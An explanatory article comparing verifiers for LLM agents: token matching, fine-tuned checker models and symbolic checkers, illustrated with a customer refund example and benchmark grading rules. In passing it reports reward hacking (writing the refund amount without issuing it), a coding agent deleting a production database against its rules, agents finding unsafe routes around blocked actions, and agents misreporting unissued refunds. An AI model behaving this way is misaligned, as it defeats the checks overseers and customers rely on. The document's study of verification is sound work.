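# Verifiers in agentic LLM systems: token-matching checks, fine-tuned checker models and symbolic checkers compared

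## What a verifier does inside an LLM agent

A verifier takes a task and an attempt at it, called a candidate, and returns a verdict or a score on whether the candidate is correct. In systems built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, the candidate may be an answer, a program, a plan, a request to run a tool, or the final state of a database. Three families of verifier are common. Token-matching checks compare text or values with an expected string, usually after putting both into a standard form. Fine-tuned checkers are language models trained on labelled examples to tell correct work from incorrect. Symbolic checkers are programs that decide a precisely stated property by running code, solving constraints or checking a proof.

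### The agent loop

An LLM on its own only turns text into text, while an LLM agent also acts on something outside itself. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents by two abilities, interactiveness and autonomy, which both come in degrees. Interactiveness is exchange with tools, databases or other agents, and autonomy is starting and carrying out actions without a person guiding each one. The survey counts a verifier as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot modify it, a condition that is not met when an agent has permission to edit its own test files.

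Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit describes the basic cycle. The model receives a request, the history so far, and a list of tools. It responds with text, tool calls, or both. The surrounding software runs the tools and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call. In the documentation's example, a user wants some failing tests fixed. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the code, edits a file, reruns the tests (they pass), and reports the fix. The test run is the verifier here, but by default the model can end the loop without running the tests.

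A developer can add a verifier, a check that the model cannot skip. For example, an online shop's agent might have to refund a customer for a water bottle and report the amount, $54.04. The agent proposes an action, a call to the shop's refund tool with an order number, an item and a card. The software carries out the call, and the agent writes to the customer. The verifier then examines the result. If it accepts the result, the job ends. Otherwise the agent tries again, preferably with an explanation of the fault, up to a set number of rounds.

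Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a commercial feature that works this way. A grader model checks the agent's files against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can read) so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. A result of "satisfied" ends the work, and "needs_revision" starts another round with the grader's explanation attached. The developer can set the maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and cannot exceed twenty. A separate result, neither an acceptance nor a rejection, covers cases where the rubric does not fit the work at all.

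### Four uses of a verdict

Agent loops already use verifiers to decide whether to stop or retry. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a feature in which an evaluator model checks whether the user's stated goal has been met each time the agent tries to finish. If it hasn't, the agent keeps working until the goal is met or the turns run out. A verifier can also locate a fault. *TrajAD* (2026) presents a fine-tuned checker that reads an agent's record during the run and, when it detects a fault, identifies the step where the fault began, so that the agent can restore the environment to its state just before that step. This works for files, but it is harder to reverse a payment that has already reached a customer's card.

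A verifier can also choose among several attempts. In best-of-N selection, the system runs the same task N times, scores every result and keeps the best. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares a verifier with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower is the success rate of a randomly picked attempt, and the upper is that of an oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct attempt if there is one. Suppose an agent gets half its refunds right and its attempts are independent. A single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, while a batch of four contains at least one correct attempt 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). A perfect verifier would therefore raise the success rate by 44 percentage points.

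Selecting among candidates requires less of a verifier than deciding when to stop, because the scores only have to rank the candidates correctly. But Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that increasing the number of candidates, N, gives an imperfect verifier more wrong ones to accept, and that taking the top score favours candidates whose scores are too high. Success can then fall as N rises. Where a program can test part of each candidate, they describe a two-stage rule that discards the candidates that fail the test and ranks the rest by a learned score. An agent whose actions have real side effects, such as issuing refunds, cannot carry out several candidates and keep the best, so it has to sample plans instead or work in a copy of the system.

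If an action cannot be undone, the verifier has to check it before it runs. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer attach a function to each tool call. If the function refuses the call, the software never executes it, and the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output. The model then usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. Failures in deployed systems show why such checks are needed. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a firm's production database in April 2026 against explicit rules in its instructions, and Air Canada's liability for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. However, blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026),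 a systematic review of 38 studies, describes a study in which checks stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes.

In training, the verifier's verdict becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts and adjusts it towards those that score well, so the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. OpenAI's graders range from formulas that measure word overlap with a reference text to a second model prompted to give a score. An error in the verifier during training affects every later job, not just the current one. If any message containing "54.04" earns the reward, a model can learn to write the number without issuing the refund. Ke and colleagues name this problem, called reward hacking, as a weakness of any design that pairs a generator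 with an evaluator.

### The refund under three verifiers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a task much like this refund. It is a benchmark, a collection of test tasks with a scoring rule, in which one model plays the customer and another works as the company's agent. Each run's score is the product of two checks, r = r_action × r_output, each worth 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one an annotator's solution produces. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required amounts as substrings, including "54.04".

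A token-matching check for the refund uses only the second factor, searching the agent's message for "54.04". A fine-tuned checker takes the whole transcript (the customer's messages, the tool calls and the replies) and returns a verdict or a probability that the run is correct. A symbolic checker queries the database and tests it against the refund rules, for example that exactly one refund exists for this item, its amount equals the price, the order had arrived, and no unrelated record has changed. Five possible runs show how the three checks can disagree.

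| What the agent did | Correct? | Token match on "54.04" | Fine-tuned checker on the transcript | Symbolic check of the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded $54.04 and reported "$54.04" | Yes | Accepts | Probably accepts | Accepts |
| Reported "$54.04" but never called the refund tool | No | Accepts | Probably rejects | Rejects |
| Refunded $54.04 and reported "54 dollars and 4 cents" | Yes | Rejects | Probably accepts | Accepts |
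| Refunded $54.04 but reported "$45.04" | No | Rejects | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| Refunded and reported $54.04 without the confirmation that the shop requires | No | Accepts | Depends on its training | Accepts |

The entries in the fine-tuned checker's column are hedged because its verdict is a statistical prediction, whose accuracy depends on how closely the training examples resemble the case. The symbolic check gives the same answer every time, but in the last two rows that answer is wrong because the database holds neither the message nor the confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own score has the problem in the last row, since a run can earn full marks even if the customer never agreed to the return.

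Developers often combine several kinds of checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of grading an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A prompted model scores the agent's empathy and how clearly it explained itself. A database check confirms that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, and a check on the agent's tool calls confirms that it verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100.

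### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can make two kinds of error: accepting wrong work (a false acceptance) or rejecting correct work (a false rejection). Suppose the agent handles 100 refunds, 60 of them correctly, and a verifier judges each one. The verifier could make up to 40 false acceptances and up to 60 false rejections.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
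| Refund correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Refund wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 54 of 62, or 87%. Recall is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, 54 of 60, or 90%, which always equals one minus the false rejection rate. Accuracy, most often the headline figure in papers, is the share of all verdicts that are right, 86 of 100, or 86%.

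A shop that closes each case once the verifier accepts the refund cares most about precision, the share of accepted refunds that are correct. Precision depends on the agent as much as on the verifier. A much weaker agent might get only 10 refunds in 100 right. With unchanged error rates, the same verifier would accept 9 of the 10 correct refunds and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Precision would drop to 9 in 27, so two of every three accepted refunds would be wrong, but accuracy would barely change, at 81%.

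These error rates assume that the verifier always returns a verdict. Coverage is the share of candidates for which it does so, rather than crashing, timing out or abstaining. If the 100 judged refunds came from a batch of 125, coverage is 80%, and the system needs a policy for the other 25. Suppose 15 of those were correct. Treating all 25 as rejected raises the false rejection rate to 21 in 75, or 28%. Treating them as accepted raises the false acceptance rate to 18 in 50, or 36%. Pitis and colleagues give their verifier a third verdict, "not applicable", and point out that it combines cases where a rule does not apply with cases where the rule applies but the record leaves compliance unclear. The system can ignore the rule in the first case, but may need to alert someone in the second.

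Soundness and completeness are guarantees, whereas the measures above are frequencies. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates its specification, the precise statement of what counts as correct. It is complete if it accepts every candidate that meets the specification. Both guarantees are relative to the specification, so the database check can be sound and still pass the unconfirmed refund, because none of its rules covers confirmation. A specification can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. In the literature they reviewed, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, was complete, scaled, captured what the requirements meant and left the agent useful.

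*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean a guarantee that no answer is missing. For example, substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't show that −2 is also one. Similarly, an agent that should issue a customer three refunds but issues only two could pass a check that examines only the refunds issued.

### With and without a reference answer

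The token match needed someone to supply "54.04" in advance. A correct answer known in advance is called a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the verifier's score as R(q, r) without a reference and R(q, gt, r) with one, where q is the question, r the response and gt the "ground truth". With a reference, the verifier only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, whereas without one it has to find out whether the response is right. For the refund, that means working through the order, the price and the shop's policy much as the agent did. Yan and colleagues found that removing the reference lowered the accuracy of prompted models by roughly 5 to 18%.

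Most published accuracy figures are for the easier task of checking an answer against a reference. *AutoVerifier* (2026), for example, reports 93.05% accuracy across four benchmarks that all provide a reference answer, but an agent at work usually has none. A figure like 93% is therefore a much better guide to how well a verifier will grade a benchmark or reward a model in training than to how well it will work inside a live agent loop.

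The training of *Fara-1.5* (2026), a family of agents that operate a computer, uses three kinds of verifier. In synthetic environments, when a task only involves looking something up, the verifier compares the agent's reply with a precomputed answer. When a task changes data, software lists the rows that differ before and after the run, and a prompted model judges whether these are exactly the intended changes. On live websites there is no ground truth, so a group of prompted models writes a rubric for the task and scores the run against it step by step.

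Sometimes a system can recompute a reference answer at run time. The shop's records contain the bottle's price, so a script can compute $54.04 and a token match can look for it. Yin calls a recomputed standard "silver", as opposed to the "gold" of a known answer. If the script takes the item number from the agent's own tool call, and the agent chose the wrong bottle, the script will compute the price for that bottle too. Yin tests a standard by whether its errors are independent of those of the system under test, and an answer from another LLM fails this test.

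### Where the families blur

Checks on mathematical answers don't fit neatly into either the token-matching or the symbolic family. A plain string comparison rejects "0.5x" when the reference is "x/2", while an algebra program can establish that the two are equal. The algebra program uses a symbolic method, but it still needs a reference answer to compare against, as a token match does. Yan and colleagues class math-verify, a widely used tool of this kind, as a rule-based function.

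A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to assess a candidate. Like a fine-tuned checker, it makes learned, statistical judgments, but without being trained for the task. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) called judging by a second model "generally not a very robust method" and preferred clearly defined rules. The company has since used evaluator models to determine when its agents may stop, though it still advises users to give the evaluators criteria that a program could measure, such as the number of passing tests.

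Other designs put a learned part and a symbolic part in sequence. Pitis and colleagues describe TRAC, in which a learned model labels simple statements about each step of a conversation as true or false, and a symbolic procedure checks the sequence of labels against a formula that states what must happen and when. In the refund example, the model would label the step where the customer confirms, and the formula would require that step to come before the refund. This would catch the run in the last row of the refund table if the model labels the confirmation correctly.

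## How token-matching checks work

Most token-matching checks extract an answer from the model's text, normalise it (rewrite it in a standard form) and compare it with a reference answer. Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* that each of these three steps is a design decision that can go wrong in its own way. If extraction or normalisation produces the wrong string, even a flawless comparison can return the wrong verdict.

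### Extracting the answer

Models usually put their answers inside sentences, so the program has to find the part to compare. It commonly does this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. *Custom Scorers*, a page in the documentation for the model-testing program lm-evaluation-harness, gives an example that searches for "The answer is" followed by digits and keeps the digits. It extracts "42" from "The answer is 42", but only "54" from "The answer is 54.04", because a decimal point is not a digit. It finds nothing in "So he has 42 cars".

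Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had this problem with its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models had to end their answers to mathematics problems with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that the grading program missed, such as one that began "So it's" and gave the fraction 1/9. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box, which the program could not read, and their scores almost tripled after Hugging Face replaced the program. The 3,751 models on the leaderboard gained an average of 61 problems out of 1,324, though some of that gain came from repairs to the later grading steps.

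The replacement was Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source tool for checking mathematical answers. According to its documentation, it tries a list of patterns from the most specific to the most general, and if a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression. General patterns find more answers, but they also match text that isn't an answer. Hugging Face advises against searching for multiple-choice letters as well as expressions, because the program would often pick up a stray A, B, C or D.

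A token-matching check needs a rule for scoring responses in which it finds no answer. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts such a response as wrong and labels its format invalid. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes this from a failure of the checker itself, such as a crash or an unreadable reference answer, which Inspect leaves out of the accuracy figure. Hugging Face, by contrast, considered it a fault to mark a correct answer wrong for its format when the test is meant to measure mathematics. The strict policy makes more sense for an agent whose output goes straight into another program, since that program couldn't read the answer either.

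### Normalising it

Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the verdict. NVIDIA's exact-match function lowercases both strings and strips spaces and punctuation, so " Paris. " matches "paris". UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a numeric mode that also removes currency symbols and thousands separators, so "$1,250" matches "1250". This mode keeps the percent sign because "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6, so a test author who wants to accept "60%" has to list it as a second correct answer. Math-Verify, by contrast, converts 10% to 0.1.

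Every removal also makes some different answers identical. Deleting all punctuation turns both "54.04" and "5,404" into "5404". Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, and a rule that drops units this way cannot tell 10 cm from 10 m. Removing too little can make the check reject correct answers. In Xin's tests, stray spaces and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused most of Math-Verify's false rejections.

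### Comparing it with the reference

The strictest comparison accepts an answer only if it matches the reference character for character. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

A substring rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. Inspect's version, whose code is printed in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, first converts both strings to lower case. For the refund in the previous section, this rule would accept "$54.04", but also "$154.04" and "I could not refund the $54.04". The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers negation and two other weaknesses: an agent can list every possible answer, or guess a reference that is too simple. A pattern can be somewhat stricter by also requiring the answer to appear in a particular place, such as the end of the output.

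A numeric rule converts both strings into numbers and allows a small difference. If a is the answer and r the reference, the two common forms are:

- absolute tolerance: |a − r| ≤ ε
- relative tolerance: |a − r| ≤ δ × |r|

The number 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by about 0.0000003, or one millionth of 1/3, so absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001 both accept it. An absolute tolerance suits quantities with a fixed smallest unit. With ε = 0.005, or half a cent, no other whole-cent amount matches $54.04. The same tolerance is far too loose for a reference of 0.001, since it would accept 0.005. A relative tolerance grows with the reference. With δ = 0.0001, it allows about half a cent on $54.04 but 54 cents on $5,404, and in Xin's tests a checker with this setting accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000. When the reference is zero, a relative tolerance allows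 no error at all. Programs can combine the two as |a − r| ≤ max(ε, δ × |r|), which allows some error at zero but is still too loose for large references.

The last rule parses both strings into algebraic expressions and tests whether their difference, a − r, simplifies to zero. Many checkers do this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Simplification can be slow, so Inspect sets a time limit and marks an answer incorrect if the check exceeds it.

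The table shows each rule applied separately to the whole answer. The programs do no normalisation, except that the numeric rule can work out a written fraction.

| Answer | Reference | Exact string | Substring | Numeric, δ = 0.0001 | Algebraic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.333333 | 1/3 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| x/2 | 0.5x | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
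| 42. | 42 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Depends on the parser |
| not 42 | 42 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

All four rules reject the last pair, although the two durations are equal. Stripping the units would not help, because 180 and 3 would still differ. A rule's author can add a conversion table for units, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, 0.5π and 90°. These are equal if the question is about angles, but a rule that compares only the two answers doesn't take the question as input.

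Math-Verify tries several comparisons in turn, starting with the strings, then the structure of the expressions (so that a + b equals b + a), then their numeric values to a set precision, and finally whether their difference simplifies to zero. It has separate procedures for sets, matrices and inequalities. One rule depends on which side is the reference. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), the program rejects "1 < x < 2", because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by copying the inequality. Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when the verdict serves as a training reward. One of them turns off the repair of malformed expressions, so that the model has to learn to write valid ones.

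### Matching without a reference answer

Much of what an agent produces has a known form, so a program can check it without a reference answer. For example, the program can check that a report is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and contains the required fields. It can also check a tool call before the call runs.

*RGFC* (2026) defines three such checks on tool calls. The tool's name must be in the registry of available tools, the call must include every required parameter, and the parameter values must appear in the user's request. Text must match whole words, a number must match a number in the request, and each element of a list must pass separately. In the refund example, these checks would catch an invented order number. However, if the customer mentioned two order numbers, they would accept the wrong one, and they would reject a correct number that the agent looked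 up after the customer wrote "my last order".

A program can check whether an action succeeded by matching the traces it leaves. One trace is the exit code, a number that a command returns when it ends, conventionally zero for success. Another is a success message, such as "passed" in a test log. Programs can misread test output. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) excluded 35 of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

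The program can also read a value back from the database, for example to confirm that the shop's records now show a refund of $54.04. However, the expected amount may be wrong if it was taken from the agent's own tool call.

### Two benchmarks that grade by matching

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models call tools correctly. It compares calls by their abstract syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts (here a function name, its parameters and their values) and leave out spacing and punctuation. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), this kind of matching requires the function name and parameters to match, values to follow rules for their data type, and lists to be in the right order. If a task needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole task. *UniACE* (2026) restates BFCL's rules and also requires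 function names to match in case and the number of calls to be exactly as expected.

In one benchmark item reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected call to the tool calc_binomial_probability sets n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6. A model could also keep n = 20 but set k = 15 and p = 0.4, which gives the same probability by calculating the chance of exactly fifteen rolls without a six. A check that compared the calls would reject the second one. For this item, BFCL compares the results of running the calls, so the second call could pass if the comparison allows for rounding.

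Optional parameters cause a similar difficulty. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), another tool-calling benchmark, treats a hotel search that omits the number of adults as equivalent to one that sets it to 1, if 1 is the default. Answer keys do not always follow such rules. Yin and colleagues dropped five BFCL tasks because the answer keys for those tasks conflicted with the rules on default values.

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including an online shop's administration pages. According to *Evaluation*, by the software company ServiceNow, the original benchmark relied on substring matching, prompted judges and the contents of web pages. ServiceNow has replaced these in a revised version, WebArena-Verified. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the agent must end each task with a JSON record giving the task type (retrieving data, changing data or navigating),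 a status and any data it found. In one task, the agent must count a shop's orders for each month from January to May. It returns "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the checker converts these to lowercase full month names before testing for an exact match.

For tasks that change data or navigate to a page, a second check usually searches the recorded network traffic for a request with the expected address, method and response status. The run passes only if every check passes. In one example from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the agent's record has the status "SUCCESS" and passes the first check, but the run fails because the traffic contains no matching request to the shop's order page.

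### Why a success message is weaker evidence than a changed state

Evidence is strong if it is much more likely to appear when the task is done than when it is not. An agent can report a refund it never issued, for example because it misread an error as a success, but the database will normally have no record of that refund. A tool's reply is better evidence than the agent's message because the agent did not write it. However, "success" may mean only that the tool accepted the request, and the payment can still fail later. Similarly, a normal server response in recorded network traffic does not establish that the intended record exists.

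A matching database state is strong evidence of success only if the correct state differs from the starting one. In some *τ-bench* tasks, the user requests something impossible, such as a change to a ticket whose terms don't allow it, and the agent should leave the database as it is. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks. Their checklist requires a state check to allow for every final state a successful run could reach and to examine records that the agent should have left alone.

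### What matching requires of its author

Token matching takes very little compute because it needs no model. It gives the same verdict each time if the software stays the same, except that heavy load on the machine can push a slow algebraic comparison over Inspect's time limit and change the verdict. ServiceNow stores a checksum, a short code that changes when a file changes, for the grading program and the task data, and it can regrade old runs from their logs. The rules are also easy to understand. Inspect's substring rule is only a few lines long, and a developer can work out by hand why it rejected an answer.

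Whoever writes a token-matching check has to foresee every acceptable form of a correct answer, because the check compares only form. Narrowing the task can make this easier. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a question about the main criticisms of a product, which became a request for the titles of all its reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer exactly, but the task no longer tests whether an agent can judge which criticisms matter.

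A deployed agent has to handle requests as users phrase them, so its developer can rarely narrow the task in this way. If the check's author forgets an acceptable form, the check rejects correct work that uses it, unless a model reviews the rejections. Lists of permitted actions have the same problem. In one of Yin and colleagues' banking tasks, an agent wrote a check that allowed only listed tools, but the list omitted a read-only query that the task permitted. The check rejected all nine correct solutions.

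## How fine-tuned checker models work

Developers make a fine-tuned checker by training an existing language model on many candidate answers labelled correct or incorrect, until it predicts the labels well. Because the checker learns from examples, they don't have to anticipate every acceptable form of an answer.

### Training on labelled candidates

The basic recipe comes from OpenAI, where Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked with models of the GPT-3 family and with GSM8K, their own collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. Training had three steps:

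1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, to solve the problems. They stopped after two passes through the training set because further training made its solutions less varied.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the reference answer. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. They trained a second model on these solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

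For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the checker scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Using the checker did not help when the training set was small, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect this was because the checker memorised right answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning.

The third step needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. The usual one is cross-entropy. If y is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and p is the checker's probability that the candidate is correct, the loss for one example is:

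L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the average loss falls. A checker that gives p = 0.9 to a correct refund incurs a loss of 0.11. If the refund is wrong, the same score incurs a loss of 2.30, about 22 times as much, so confident mistakes raise the average most. If the checker cannot tell a group of candidates apart and 70% of them are correct, its loss on the group is lowest when it gives each one 0.7. A score is therefore an estimate of how often similar candidates were correct in the training data.

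Labels can also come from a test run, a person or a larger model. For a program, the developer runs a test suite and labels the program correct if it passes. Errors in the labels carry over into the checker. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some of their solutions were labeled correct because they reached the right answer, even though the reasoning was faulty. Similarly, a checker trained on *τ-bench*'s scores would learn to accept refunds that the customer never confirmed.

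### Scoring the outcome or each step

The 2021 checker judged outcomes, using labels that marked whether each whole solution ended in the right answer. A step checker, which researchers usually call a process reward model, scores each step separately. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) with first demonstrating that scoring each step improves mathematical reasoning.

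Step labels are more work to produce. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a process in which a human annotator reads the question, a standard solution and the model's solution, and looks for the first significant error. This is a step that is wrong or that must be revised for the solution to succeed. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect.

Later projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM (both 2024) replaced the annotators with sampling. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step's estimated value is 0.75. This value measures the chance of success from that point, which can differ from the step's correctness because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. For agents, there is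 often little alternative to such estimates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is rarely clear-cut, and also mentions newer work that takes step labels from formal verification tools.

To accept or rank a whole run, the system must combine the step scores into one number. Suppose an agent looks up the order (0.98), checks that it has arrived (0.95), issues the refund without asking the customer to confirm (0.40) and reports the amount (0.97). The table compares this run with two others.

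| Run | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund | 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Four doubtful steps | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Twenty good steps | 0.95 each | 0.36 | 0.95 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole run is right. But small doubts accumulate, so twenty good steps score no better than four steps with one probable fault. The minimum avoids this by using only the weakest step's score, so it ignores every other doubt. The two rules can rank runs differently. The refund scores higher than the run with four doubtful steps under the product, but lower under the minimum. An average would be worse than either for detecting a single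 fault, since the refund still averages 0.83.

The labelling scheme also affects these numbers. A checker trained on first-error labels should give the refund's fourth step a low score too, because that step comes after a mistake. If the step scored 0.20 instead of 0.97, the product would fall to 0.07 because the same mistake would count twice.

### Direct and reasoned verdicts

A discriminative checker reads the candidate and outputs a score or label directly. A generative checker writes text, which can include reasoning before the verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes two versions. One fine-tunes a model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the score, so it writes text but does no visible reasoning. The other writes out its reasoning first:

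score = P("Yes" | question, candidate, reasoning)

The checker's reasoning varies between runs, so it can judge a candidate several times and pool the verdicts. Using this kind of voting to choose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a checker with 9 billion parameters raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. GenPRM (2025) applied the same approach to step checking, and writes an explanation for each step before labeling it.

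An explanation is especially useful in a correction loop, where an agent can work out what to change from "the customer never confirmed" but not from a score of 0.36. Generating one takes more computation, though, and the explanation can be wrong.

Much current work no longer follows the designs of 2021 and 2023. Sampling or larger models now produce many of the labels that people once wrote, and many newer checkers generate reasoning before they give a verdict. Verdicts without prior reasoning are still used in checkers that have the easier task of comparing an answer with a reference.

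### Three models that compare answers

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to replace rules such as Math-Verify's. General-Reasoner's checker is called general-verifier. All three checkers receive the question, the reference answer and the candidate.

| | xVerify | CompassVerifier | general-verifier |
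|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 to 32 billion | 3, 7 or 32 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training examples | 43,204 | 96,832 | Gemini 2.0's answers to questions from the web |
| Main source of labels | GPT-4o, with human review of difficult cases | DeepSeek-V3, plus synthetic examples | Gemini 2.0 |
| Part of the candidate it reads | Full response | Full response | Extracted short answer |
| Output | Correct or incorrect | Correct, incorrect or invalid | Reasoning, then true or false |

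To build xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to 24 sets of questions. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, with different prompts, and people then labelled the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. To keep the checker from depending on one format, Chen and colleagues rewrote answers as equivalent expressions, renumbered multiple-choice options and varied the final sentence in more than 1,000 ways. xVerify reads the whole response, so it needs no separate extraction step. General-verifier receives only the extracted answer, so failing to find that answer harms it as much as it harms a token match.

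Liu and colleagues began with more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three small models agreed, because these were too easy to be of much use in training. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest with several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool, and people labelled a selection of the others, mainly for the test set. Because a model can be consistently wrong, experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and recorded the causes of any wrong labels. The team used these error patterns to generate 24,294 new training examples. They added another 18,118 to train the checker to recognise equivalent formulas.

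Many of the patterns depend on the question. For example, an unsimplified formula that equals the reference normally counts as correct, but not if the question asks for the simplest form. The third label, "invalid", covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as faulty questions and references.

Ma and colleagues give examples of answers that Math-Verify rejected and their model accepted, such as 4.9 N·m for a reference of 4.9 J (the two units are equivalent for work). Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, their model accepted 78.7% and the rule-based check accepted 22.2%. This is good evidence that the model rejects fewer correct answers, as far as Gemini's judgments can be trusted. The comparison doesn't measure false acceptances, because the sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong.

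Fine-tuned checker models do not solve the problem themselves. Liu and colleagues instruct the checker to treat the standard answer as always correct and to ignore errors in the reasoning.

### Checkers that use tools

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that works without a reference answer and can run code. They argue that a checker that only reads and reasons tends to repeat the mistakes in a plausible solution. In one of their examples, a solution to a counting problem gives the number of ways to choose 3 things from 34 as 5,884. A generative checker repeated this figure and accepted the solution. Their checker calculated the number in Python, got 5,984 and rejected the solution.

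The checker, called Agentic Verifier, examines each candidate solution in two roles. The forward agent starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward agent starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies everything the problem requires. For example, if a problem asks for a positive number whose square is 4, a candidate could solve the equation correctly but answer −2. The backward agent should detect that −2 is not positive.

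Both agents work in three stages. They first divide the solution into small steps and plan what to check. They then go through the plan, running Python where a calculation is needed and reading the result before they continue. Finally, each agent answers "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" becomes its score. The system combines the two scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B, to play both roles:

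1. They sampled eight solutions to each of a large number of mathematics problems and labelled them by reference answer. They dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight wrong.
2. A language model played the forward or backward agent and wrote records of complete checks, including the Python calls. They kept a record only if its verdict matched the label.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 of these records.
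4. They continued with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other.

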